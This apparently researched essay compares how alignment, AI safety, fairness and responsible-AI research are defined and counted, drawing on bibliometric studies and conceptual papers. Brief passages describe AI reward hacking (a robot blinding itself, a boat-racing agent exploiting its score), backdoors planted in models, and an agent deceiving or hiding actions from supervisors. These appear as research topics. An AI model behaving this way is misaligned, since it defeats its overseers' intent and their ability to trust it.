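# Comparing research effort on AI alignment, safety and fairness: where the category lines fall and what they do to the counts

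## Alignment, safety, fairness and responsible AI: what the words refer to

Alignment, AI safety, fairness and responsible AI are four overlapping names for work on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm or acting against the wishes of the people who build and use them. Researchers, funders and critics often claim that one of the four gets too little effort compared with the others. Checking such a claim means first deciding how to classify work that fits several of the names, then counting papers, people or money.

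*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), published by the AI company Anthropic in April 2022, shows the difficulty of separating these terms. Crowdworkers held conversations with language models and chose between two possible replies at each step. Some asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke the model into abusive language, or into helping to plan a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful reply. The researchers then trained the chatbot towards the replies that people preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

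Bai and colleagues regard their work as alignment research and call the chatbot's training "alignment training". It could also count as capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more able or more useful. After the training, the two larger models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better on standard language tests given without worked examples, and models already specialised in code got better at programming. Small models got worse. The work could also be filed under bias and abuse, since toxic language was one of its targets and the team measured the chatbot's gender bias and its attitudes to racial and religious groups. That case seems to me too weak to stand alone, because the training made the chatbot more positive about every group but left the large models with gender biases very similar to those they had started with.

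### Where the four labels come from

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals and values their developers or users intend. It is narrower than AI safety, but the two have common origins. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the safety tradition to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that machines far more intelligent than people might threaten human survival.

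The technical agenda came in 2016, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the general worry into problems that machine-learning researchers could run experiments on. Their subject was accidents: unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- It might knock over a vase because that makes the cleaning faster (negative side effects).
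- It might switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean (reward hacking).
- It has to learn which stray objects to throw away, although its owners can't check every decision (scalable oversight).
- It should try out mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- Habits that it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

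Amodei and colleagues placed fairness outside their five problems, in a list of related ones near the end that also included privacy, security, abuse, transparency and policy. They said that many of these overlap with accidents. So fairness began as a topic related to the safety agenda but separate from it, and people have disagreed about the boundary ever since. In its broad sense, AI safety is work on preventing unintended harm from AI systems, which usually includes robustness and explainability and sometimes bias. The narrow sense, frontier safety, covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk from highly capable systems. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe that many safety researchers would accept a broad definition if offered one, yet often treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal in practice. They also explain that the boundary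 affects who collaborates with whom and whom policymakers consult as experts.

Fairness research deals with discrimination, stereotyping and unequal performance across social groups. It is part of a wider field, AI ethics, which also covers privacy, accountability, participation and the governance of present harms. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is one of two conferences in that field that began in February 2018. It first met in New York as FAT* and took its present name after the 2020 meeting. It grew out of workshops on fairness in machine learning that had run for more than four years. The first programme had 17 peer-reviewed papers, two of which won awards. One was about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in automated classification, and the other was about software that helps screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Pennsylvania.

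The other conference, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), had a broader scope from the start. Its organisers named value alignment as a concern alongside data handling, bias, regulation and job losses. In the AIES *Program Guide* (2018), the first technical session is on value alignment and the second is on bias and fairness. The sponsors included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute, two organisations concerned with catastrophic risk.

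FAccT has since moved some way towards alignment as well. Its call for papers for 2027 lists "value alignment and human feedback" and sociotechnical approaches to AI safety among its topics, but excludes work on "purely hypothetical concerns". A count that treats every paper at these two conferences as ethics will therefore include some alignment research.

Companies are the main users of the term "responsible AI", which they apply to teams and internal rules that may cover any mix of fairness, safety, privacy, security and legal compliance. It doesn't identify a research community as the other three terms do. Academics also use it, but inconsistently. Roytburg and Miller include it among their ethics keywords, whereas Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, use it as an umbrella for safety and ethics together. Counting a company's "responsible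 AI" team as fairness research is therefore a guess unless one knows what its members work on.

### What people count, and what "neglected" means

Papers are the easiest unit to count because conferences publish their proceedings. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. But each paper counts equally, however much work it took. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has six authors and reports no large experiment, while the chatbot paper has 31 authors and also required crowdworkers and the computing to train a model with 52 billion parameters.

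Counting people measures labour more directly than counting papers. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person working full time or several part-timers who add up to one. Author lists are a poor substitute. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah are authors of both papers just mentioned, so a careless count would include each of them twice, and author lists don't show whether someone worked on a paper for a week or a year. Money, the third unit, can cover salaries and computing as well as grants, but a company's accounts rarely show what one research topic cost. The units can also give different results. If thirty academics write one paper each and thirty engineers write one paper together, the two groups are the same size, but the academics have produced thirty times as many papers.

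People ordinarily call a problem neglected when it gets little effort, usually suggesting that it deserves more. Those choosing between causes use neglectedness as a guide to how much one more researcher or dollar would achieve. Such judgements go out of date. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote that side effects and reward hacking had received little study, while safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizable literature. Their assessment is little evidence of how much study these topics get now, but it shows that one field can contain both crowded and little-studied topics.

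Each side complains that the other gets more than its share. Silva, for instance, argues that AI safety has used political and monetary influence to overshadow AI ethics, while many safety researchers think present harms draw attention away from catastrophic ones. According to Roytburg and Miller, both communities warn that alignment gets too little investment, but they disagree about what alignment means.

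### Separate people, overlapping subjects

Safety and ethics researchers mostly don't work together, and much of this dispute would be pointless if they always did. Roytburg and Miller used keyword lists and then a language model to select 6,442 safety or ethics papers from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each selected paper by its keywords, and 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both. Then they drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking co-authors.

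In that network, 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp. The share is 73.5% among links that involve a safety researcher and 68.2% among those that involve an ethics researcher. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the camps counts once in the overall figure but is also counted in each camp's figure. If there were 100 such links, there would be about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, would stay within one camp. If two camps of similar size mixed at random, the share would be about 50%, so the separation is large.

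The same arithmetic leaves no room for a third group, yet 51% of authors in the network are "mixed", with keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller must either have left these people out of the 83.1% or assigned each of them to a camp, and either way the headline makes the divide look cleaner than it is. But a single stray ethics keyword is enough to classify a safety researcher as "mixed".

Keywords can also miss part of what a paper covers. The safety list includes "human feedback" and the ethics list includes "hate speech". The Anthropic chatbot paper would count only as safety research based on its title and abstract, even though it also measures racial, religious and gender bias.

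A second, often-quoted finding from the same study deserves less weight. The best-connected 5% of authors sit on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that join the two camps, and the top 1% sit on 58.0%. (In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller write 5% of *papers*, but the results are for authors.) When they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random over the same network, the top 5% still sat on 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people writing with a great many others, and has little to do with safety and ethics in particular.

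Their figures on distance indicate a real but modest gap. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected if labels were assigned at random. The share is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers. Because ethics researchers are less connected to each other than to safety researchers by this measure, part of the apparent gap between the two groups may reflect sparse connections within ethics.

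AI ethics and AI safety research overlap more in their subjects than in the people who work on them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,555 papers: 1,775 from the FAccT and AIES conferences, representing ethics, and 1,780 on safety, drawn from an earlier collection and from 35 labs and individual researchers. The near-equal totals don't indicate the relative size of the fields, because the ethics papers are the full output of two conferences, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled the safety papers themselves. One of the two then sorted all the papers by the risks they address and the remedies they propose, using only titles and abstracts.

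Some topics appeared almost entirely in either ethics or safety papers. Only ethics papers covered the lack of recourse for people harmed by automated decisions, the management of workers by algorithm, and data collection without consent. Only safety papers covered tampering with an AI's reward signal, self-improving systems, and collusion between AI agents. The two fields also differ in method, since ethics researchers often involve the affected people in their studies and safety researchers almost never do.

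Ethics and safety research share many topics, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use, and systems that fail when the data change, but they can study the same topic for different reasons. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations of a model's decision so that someone can hold its makers to account after a failure, while safety researchers tend to want them to prevent the failure. It is harder to tell whether the two literatures are converging. The wording of safety abstracts has become more like that of ethics abstracts over time, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that AI writing tools, which make all scientific prose sound alike, may explain some of the change.

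Papers on AI safety and AI ethics share topics but rarely engage with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model rate how far each paper deals with the other field, and 95.4% fell into the category they call disengagement. That label probably makes most of these papers sound more dismissive than they are, because someone writing about noisy training data has no particular reason to bring up the dispute between safety and ethics. Of the 163 papers that did engage, 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems and 32 tried to discredit the other side.

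Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find the most striking overlap between ethics and safety research in methods for learning what people value and prefer. Ethics researchers study how to elicit values from different groups of people, and safety researchers study how to train a system to follow those values. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train ChatGPT in 2022, belongs to both fields.

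## Choosing a definition before counting

When work such as RLHF belongs to both fields, the person counting has to decide where it goes, and that decision can settle the result. It's best to start with the claim itself. Nobody can check "AI safety is neglected compared with fairness" until someone adds what the two fields include, which unit to count, over what period, and whose effort matters. Here are two versions that someone could check:

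- In 2022, researchers published fewer papers on frontier safety than on fairness at the main machine-learning conferences.
- In 2026, the largest AI companies employ fewer full-time equivalents on fairness than on frontier safety.

Both could be true, although they support opposite complaints.

The period a count covers matters partly because the names of the fields keep changing. In the essay *Alignment and safety part one what is AI safety*, a founding research director of what is now the UK's AI Security Institute recalls that people worried about human extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. They hoped to gain respectability by including problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Later they popularised "AI existential safety" to restore the original focus. By 2021 "alignment" was the more specific term for their work, yet a researcher recently told the director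 that they did alignment and not "that crazy safety stuff". These are one person's recollections, but they suggest that someone counting keywords over several years could mistake a change of label for the growth of a field.

Anyone counting research also has to decide whether a project may belong to two fields. Suppose 100 papers include 40 on safety alone, 40 on fairness alone and 20 on both. If the shared papers count toward both fields, each field has 60. If the coder puts each paper in only one field, as Silva does, the count could range from 60 safety and 40 fairness papers to 40 safety and 60 fairness, depending on which subject the coder considers the main one.

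All this should be written down before the counting starts, because someone who chooses the definition afterwards can choose one that gives the answer they want. Silva did this well, stating in advance which results would contradict the expectations behind the study.

### Any harm from AI

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the widest of the four rules compared here. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on biased hiring software and work on AI-assisted bioterrorism therefore both belong to AI safety.

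The rule still leaves out a good deal of AI ethics. Research on whether power exercised through AI is legitimate isn't naturally about harm, and neither is research on how AI could give people new forms of political representation. The rule also leaves out some work on accountability, because its main goal is justice for people a system has already harmed.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reach their rule by conceptual engineering, which means asking what a concept ought to cover rather than how people use it. They think a good concept of AI safety should explain why the field's typical projects belong together and should help reduce harm.

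Harding and Kirk-Giannini give an explanatory argument against tying the definition of AI safety to catastrophe. Most technical safety researchers experiment on existing models, and studies of robustness or interpretability apply to small harms as well as catastrophic ones, so a definition tied to catastrophe would divide this research. The harms can also share a cause. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because its training text contained both. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject a definition based on safety engineering, because it would exclude proposals to license large models and philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, neither of which uses an engineer's methods.

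The example of hate speech and bombs is a good one, but it doesn't apply to everything the rule covers. Hiring software that learned from decades of discrimination and an AI agent that hides its actions from its supervisors have little in common beyond being harmful. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also complain that, if safety means preventing future catastrophes, two teams could run similar experiments and only the team that mentioned future systems would count. Their own rule has the same weakness because it depends on a team's aim. If two teams study how the same small neural network works, one to make AI safer and the other out of curiosity, only the first team is doing safety research under their rule.

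In their normative argument, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. One ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent, another automatically puts catastrophic risks from future systems first, and the third admits only engineering. They conclude that the first would prevent the most harm, because the other two discard useful projects and ignore useful experts. This is nearly true by definition if people can tell which projects prevent the most harm, but safety and ethics researchers disagree about exactly that, and a broader definition wouldn't make them better at judging it. The point about experts is stronger. A government that consults only specialists in bioweapons and rogue AI, because their job titles include "safety", will probably write poor rules on hiring software.

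The main problem with counting such a wide category is that the total can hide a neglected part. Suppose 1,000 people work on preventing harm from AI, 50 of them on catastrophic risks. If the total grows to 2,000 while the 50 fall to 40, safety research counted this way has doubled, even though work on catastrophic risks has shrunk by a fifth. The total could hide a decline in fairness research in the same way.

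Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer a related worry, that work on catastrophe would lose priority under their rule. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented more harm, though they suspect that it doesn't. That may be right about priorities, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only the total. They also recommend that AI companies stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, which would make it even harder to find out how many people work on each.

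Fearnley and Habli (2025) worry that the word "safety" is losing its meaning. Their paper, *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, compares current usage with that of safety engineers, for whom a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI the meaning has spread to new kinds of harm (systemic injustice and existential risk) and to milder ones, such as anxiety caused by chatbots. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compared this to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and lay-offs as well.

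Fearnley and Habli also see benefits, since a wider definition pushes developers to specify which harms they have dealt with, but they don't judge whether the change is good overall. In their history, bias and existential risk are equally new to the concept of safety, which is awkward for both camps. This is more convincing for bias, because extinction is hard to describe as anything but a risk to human health, although they point out that existential risk also covers the loss of human autonomy.

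### Catastrophic harm

A much narrower rule counts only frontier safety, meaning work on catastrophic risks from highly capable systems. AI companies apply a similar rule in their frontier safety frameworks, which commit them to extra safeguards once a model reaches certain dangerous abilities. According to Silva, these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control.

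One reason for treating these risks separately is that nobody could recover from the worst of them, an existential catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, explain this with "nines of reliability". If a system avoids failure with probability p, its number of nines is k = −log₁₀(1 − p), so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. If existential catastrophes struck at random at a constant rate, one more nine would divide the rate by ten and make civilisation last ten times as long on average. Extra nines would therefore remain valuable well beyond the level of reliability that is enough for most products.

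Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that the calculation is simplistic, and it doesn't show how likely AI is to cause such a catastrophe. But people who think the risk is tiny can still accept the category, because they can count work on a risk without agreeing about its size.

Silva objects that the severity rule determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. Most company frameworks contain no threshold for racial discrimination, even where a model systematically disadvantages Black people in housing, employment or criminal justice. The objection has some merit, since millions of smaller injustices could add up to more harm than a serious cyberattack. But a severity rule can include discrimination, and Silva mentions two frameworks that do. NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination "at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review it, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes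 of ordinary use. The other companies chose to list different kinds of event, which may reflect whose interests they had in mind, though the lists alone can't prove it.

Silva nevertheless uses the narrow rule to count papers, because it governs when companies act. Silva acknowledges that the rule assigns most work on social bias to ethics, which makes it partly true by construction that race research is ethics research. The study therefore includes measures that don't depend on the label, such as the vocabulary authors use for racial harm. The rule is also looser than it sounds, because it admits general work on aligning, interpreting or securing advanced models. Only 28 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers are mainly about AI control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

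### A list of technical problems

Another approach is to list the field's problems and count the work on each. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divide machine-learning safety into four:

- Robustness is the ability to withstand attacks and rare events. A self-driving car might meet a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down.
- Monitoring includes finding functions that someone has hidden in a model. An attacker could train a face-recognition system to open the door to anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery.
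- Alignment includes specifying goals that a system can't exploit. An AI in a boat-racing game got a high score by going the wrong way and crashing into other boats.
- Systemic safety means using machine learning to make an AI system's surroundings safer, for example by defending computer networks.

Hendrycks and colleagues place fairness both inside and outside the scope of safety research. They list it with privacy and ethics as a related area that they support but leave out of their scope, but under alignment they name it as one of the values that systems should learn. Someone who trains a model to make fair decisions could then count as a safety researcher, while someone who finds discrimination in an existing model probably wouldn't.

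A list lets coders match papers to topics without guessing what the researchers hoped to achieve. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a shorter list of three topics: robustness, interpretability and reward learning (getting a system to learn what its goal should be). They worked from a map of the scientific literature that groups papers into clusters by their citations. A keyword search produced 42 clusters. They narrowed these to 13 by reading titles, then to eight by reading a sample of abstracts from each of the 13.

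Even so, they had to make many judgement calls. They didn't search for "distributional shift", although it is one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, because people use the phrase throughout machine learning. They also dropped a cluster on robots whose movements people can predict, which someone else might well call safety research.

Counting by topic also includes work regardless of its purpose. The largest of the eight clusters was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a system fail. In a famous case, tiny changes to a photograph of a school bus led a classifier to label it an ostrich. Such research might help secure a dangerous AI system, or it might only improve a score on an image test. The cluster held 4,406 of the 15,197 papers, so a reader who doubts that this is safety research would cut the total by more than a quarter.

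### Intended function

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes statistics on AI research, wrote its own definition because it found no authoritative one. It counts work that is mainly about getting AI systems to "perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use.

ETO usually includes research on robustness, explainability, alignment, monitoring, testing, and undesired bias in AI systems or their data. It usually excludes normative arguments about what fairness should mean and most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. Most policy research is unlikely to qualify because it deals more with people's incentives than with how to build or deploy a system. ETO also distinguishes between debating an ethical principle and applying it. An article presenting a method for making AI systems follow utilitarian values would probably count,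 but one arguing that utilitarianism is the best moral theory probably would not.

Some of ETO's exclusions are surprising. It leaves out research agendas, so those by Amodei and colleagues and by Hendrycks and colleagues, which helped define the field, ordinarily wouldn't count. It also excludes work on AI that detects intruders in computer networks, which Hendrycks and colleagues include under systemic safety, on the grounds that hacking exists independently of AI.

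Whether research fits ETO's definition depends partly on a system's "intended function", which developers often don't state. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, ETO assumes that they don't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. Deaths caused by self-driving cars and illegal discrimination by credit scores therefore count as side effects. But some systems do harm by working as intended. If a government openly builds software to track down dissidents, the tracking is the intended function, and research on how to prevent it would seem to fall outside ETO's definition, though the Safety Conception would include it.

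ETO's totals come from a classifier that imitates human judgement. Analysts first labelled articles by hand, revising the definition as they went. The team then wrote simple labelling rules, based on keywords and other clues, and kept those with a precision of at least 74%. They used these rules to label more articles and trained the final classifier on the results. ETO describes its definition as "broad by design" and tells readers to treat the numbers as estimates.

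### Motive, method and effect

The four rules also differ in the evidence they use to place a project in a field. The Safety Conception relies on the researcher's motive, the technical list and ETO's definition rely mostly on the method or subject, and the severity rule can rely on either. None of them measures a project's likely effect.

Suppose two engineers train chatbots not to make sexist remarks. One wants less sexism in the world, and the other wants practice in controlling AI before it becomes dangerous. Sorting by motive puts them in different fields even if their code is identical. Motive is therefore a good guide to what researchers care about but not to the work they do.

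The motivation behind a paper is hard to observe. Roytburg and Miller define safety and ethics by their intellectual traditions and note that the fields share terms but differ in motivation, but they sort papers largely by those terms. Silva had a language model judge from each abstract how central safety or ethics was to the paper's purpose, and dropped papers where it was a side note. A second model agreed on 85% of papers, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was 0.46. Kappa was 0.89 for the simpler decision of whether a paper belonged to either field. The gap between the two kappas exaggerates how much harder the first judgment is, because kappa tends to be low when most papers get the same label, as 77% did in that judgment.

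Sorting by method or subject is easier, but words can mislead. Silva points out that "alignment" can mean lining up images and "bias" can be a purely statistical term.

An effect test would count a project as safety research if it makes AI safer than it would otherwise have become. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend something close to this. They point out that a team can raise a model's score on a safety test by making the model more intelligent, and that intelligence can help or harm safety. They call such gains "capabilities externalities" and want researchers to measure general ability alongside safety. They also doubt that a well-meaning organisation makes the world safer by racing ahead of its competitors.

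In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on safety tests correlate with general ability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 ability tests, put them on a common scale and calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. It captured about 71% of the variation, so it serves as a summary of general ability. They then correlated the models' ranking on this summary with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation near 100% suggests that the safety test mostly measures general ability, and they treated anything under 40% as low.

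It was hard to guess from a test's subject how its scores would correlate with a model's ability. The correlation was −37% for BBQ, a bias test that asks a model ambiguous questions about people, but 77% for a version that supplies the missing information. For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one common measure had a correlation of 20% and another had 96% on the same language test. Two teams working on the same problem could therefore look like safety researchers or capabilities researchers, depending on how they measure success.

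These figures describe tests, though, and a team that uses a poor test may still have found a way to make models safer. The correlations can't separate general ability from other differences between models, such as how much safety training they received. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers may be different now. The effects of research probably matter most, but nobody can look them up for thousands of papers.

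### Five projects under four rules

The rules are easiest to compare on particular projects. In the table below, the hiring audit checks whether recruitment software gives Black applicants lower scores than other applicants with the same qualifications. The interpretability project determines how a tiny neural network adds numbers. The privacy method trains a medical model without exposing patients' records, and the vision project keeps stickers on a stop sign from causing a car's vision system to misidentify it. The last project tests whether an advanced language model deceives its supervisors.

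| Project | Any harm | Catastrophic harm | Technical problems | Intended function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring-bias audit | Yes | No, unless large-scale discrimination is on the list | No, fairness is a related area | Yes, as undesired bias |
| Interpretability of a toy model | Only if the aim is to reduce harm | No, unless it is a step towards understanding advanced models | Probably, as a way to inspect models | Unclear, because the link to real use is indirect |
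| Privacy method | Yes | No | No, privacy is a related area | Usually not |
| Robustness of a vision model | Yes | No, the system is too limited | Yes | Yes |
| Test for deception | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the test for deception counts under every rule. The severity rule includes one of the five projects, and the harm rule includes four or five. If a strict coder leaves the toy model out of ETO's category, the technical list and ETO's definition each include three projects, but the technical list includes the toy model instead of the hiring audit. Two studies could therefore report the same amount of safety research even though only one includes fairness work.

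### Matching the rule to the question

The harm rule and ETO's definition are poor choices for comparing safety with fairness because both count bias work as safety. The severity rule separates the two better. It suits the claim that catastrophic risk gets too little attention, as long as nobody presents the result as a count of all AI safety research.

The technical list is better for following changes within machine learning, such as a move from robustness to monitoring. ETO's definition suits broad questions about publishing, such as which countries publish the most research on making AI work as intended. A government that wants to know how much research of any kind protects people from AI should use the harm rule and publish subtotals. For judging whether the research makes AI safer, a small sample with measured effects would be more useful than any of these counts.

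The definition of fairness research needs to be about as broad as the definition of safety research. Someone who counts philosophical papers on power-seeking AI as safety research should also count philosophical papers on what fairness means. Leaving out both would also be reasonable, but leaving out only one would bias the comparison.

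## Counting papers: what existing studies include and find

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the largest count of AI safety papers, uses ETO's broad definition of safety. It counts about 45,000 AI safety articles released between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Safety research grew by 312% over that period, but AI research as a whole also grew. The safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, so safety's share of AI citations would be about 3.5%.

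ETO counts work on undesired bias as safety research, so its 2% figure can't show that fairness gets more attention than safety. *The state of global AI safety research*, an earlier edition of ETO's count, lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the notable clusters of safety research. The total of 45,000 articles doesn't show what share of them is about fairness.

The articles come from a collection of more than 280 million scholarly works in every discipline. One classifier identifies those about AI, and another identifies those about AI safety. ETO's *Documentation* describes a test of the safety classifier against articles that staff had labelled by hand. Staff had given the safety label to about 73% of the articles the classifier marked as safety (its precision), and the classifier found about 80% of the articles staff had labelled as safety (its recall). The wrongly included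 and missed articles partly cancel in the count. If 73.1% of the 45,000 articles are correctly marked, about 32,900 are safety articles. If those are 79.8% of all safety articles, the true number is about 41,200.

That correction is probably too small. Some of the hand-labelled articles came from conferences and workshops chosen for their relevance to safety. Safety articles are much rarer in AI research at large, so the classifier has more chances there to label other articles as safety by mistake.

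ETO has since moved the period forward to 2019–2024. Its country tables don't give world totals, but dividing a country's article count by its share gives an estimate. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of the world's, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. For AI research as a whole, it lists 261,681 American articles (14%) and 459,932 Chinese ones (25%), both of which imply a total of about 1.85 million. Safety articles therefore make up about 3% of AI research.

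The rise from 2% to 3% is smaller than it looks. ETO describes the 2017–2022 share as 2%, but its 30,000 safety articles are 2.5% of the roughly 1.2 million AI articles that *The state of global AI research* gives for those years. ETO's collection also lost about 7% of its publications when it dropped Web of Science, a commercial database, according to *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*. The loss was fairly even across fields, so it should have affected the totals more than the share.

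### Safety against ethics at the main conferences

The counts that separate safety from ethics cover only conferences. Roytburg and Miller selected 6,442 papers, which split almost evenly between the two. Of these, 44.6% matched only safety keywords, 45.9% matched only ethics keywords (85 more papers), and the rest matched both.

That lead is smaller than the likely errors in the selection. Roytburg and Miller tested their 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords on 225 papers whose subject they already knew. The keywords caught 91% of the safety papers but only 80% of the ethics papers. They also matched many irrelevant papers, so a language model then screened the titles and abstracts and removed nearly half of the matches. This step could not recover papers that the keywords had missed.

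If the same rates held for the whole collection, a complete count would have about 3,170 papers on safety alone and 3,700 on ethics alone, so the two would no longer be tied. These numbers are rough because each rate is based on 75 papers. The test papers also came from the surveys that had supplied the keywords, so the real rates are probably lower.

A gap in Roytburg and Miller's data has the opposite effect. When they collected their papers, the official databases didn't yet include the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. Silva's study included them, and they made up 8,616 of its papers for 2025, or 43%. Safety research was growing quickly by then, so including them would probably have raised the count for safety more than the count for ethics.

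Silva used a language model to sort papers from ten conferences into four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, and general machine learning. Only frontier safety counted as safety. After a second pass removed papers where safety or ethics was a minor topic, the number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, while the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. Most of the growth in safety papers came after 2023, when there were 160. There were 580 in 2024.

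People could use these figures to support opposite claims. Ethics researchers published nearly twice as many papers as safety researchers over the six years (4,226 against 2,182), but safety researchers published 69 more in 2025. The six-year total is a poor guide to which field is neglected now. The 2025 figures are much better, but I read them as a tie because the gap is small and Silva's two models agreed least on the second pass.

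The choice of conferences matters at least as much as the choice of years. Silva's ten conferences include three devoted to ethics and none to safety. Without those three, safety leads by 1,255 papers to 836 in 2025, but leaving them out would undercount ethics, since about a third of its papers appear there. Roytburg and Miller's sample has a similar imbalance, although it also includes a smaller conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. FAccT and AIES supplied less than 1.5% of the papers collected but 21% of those selected.

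Besides assigning most work on social bias to ethics, Silva had to write rules for other subjects that both fields claim:

- Research on how models work inside counts as safety, even if the model is a toy, but explanations meant for people affected by a decision count as ethics.
- Training a model without exposing private data counts as ethics, but attacks that extract private data from a language model count as safety.

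Someone else could reasonably change any of these rules. The privacy rule has a large effect, because fairness and discrimination make up only about 42% of the ethics class and privacy is the next-largest part. The ethics total is therefore a poor measure of fairness research for a comparison with safety.

Grouping privacy with fairness might even change whether safety or fairness has more papers in another count. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, uses keywords to find "responsible AI" papers at six conferences. There were 1,521 in 2025, up 19% from 1,278 the year before. Security and safety had 641, fairness and bias 462, transparency and explainability 405, and privacy and data governance 248, with some papers in more than one group. Safety has far more papers than fairness alone, but fairness and privacy together have up to 710, depending on how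 many papers deal with both.

Some changes in the Stanford HAI data are suspiciously large. The number of papers from the United States fell from 788 to 394 in one year, while China's rose from 322 to 812. At AAAI, a general AI conference, the responsible-AI share fell from about 13% to 8%. A change in how the institute collected or matched the papers seems at least as likely as a real change in research that fast.

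### Why a narrower definition can give a larger share

In 2026, a team had a language model classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019, using only titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 of them as frontier safety. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS.

The 8.3% share for frontier safety is nearly three times ETO's share for safety, even though ETO defines safety much more broadly. Much of the difference is due to dates. ETO's 3% is an average for 2019–2024, and most of the frontier safety papers came after that. The table compares the three counts over similar years, using ETO totals calculated from its country figures.

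| What the count covers | Years | All papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-language AI research, broad safety | 2019–2024 | about 1,850,000 | about 56,000 | 3.0% |
| ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, frontier safety | 2019–2024 | 31,566 | 585 | 1.9% |
| Ten conferences, frontier safety | 2020–2024 | 49,130 | 900 | 1.8% |

Over similar years, the narrower definition does give a smaller share, but the small size of the difference needs explaining. ETO has nearly a hundred times as many safety papers as the three conferences, but its share is only about 1.6 times as large.

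The reason is that the safety papers are divided by different totals. ETO's total is almost 60 times as large as that of the three conferences. ETO's safety articles alone outnumber everything the three conferences published in those years.

Much of that total is research that applies AI in other fields. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine between 2019 and 2024, about a tenth of all AI research in English. An article about training a model to find tumours in scans will usually not be about safety, so it lowers safety's share. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS publish mostly on machine-learning methods and include few such articles. Dividing their 585 safety papers by ETO's total would give 0.03%, but this would not show how much of the research at those conferences is about safety.

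The country figures show the same effect. Safety makes up about 4.5% of AI articles with American authors and 1.5% of those with Chinese authors. Chinese authors write far more AI articles overall, which lowers the world share. That share could keep falling even if safety research grew in both countries.

The number of papers is therefore usually more helpful than the share for judging whether a topic is neglected. If more hospitals experiment with AI, the share of papers on misalignment can fall even when the amount of work on it doesn't. Shares are better for judging priorities within one community, such as how much of its programme a conference gives to safety. They also help distinguish growing interest in a topic from growth in the whole field. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025, so the number of papers on almost any topic would have grown.

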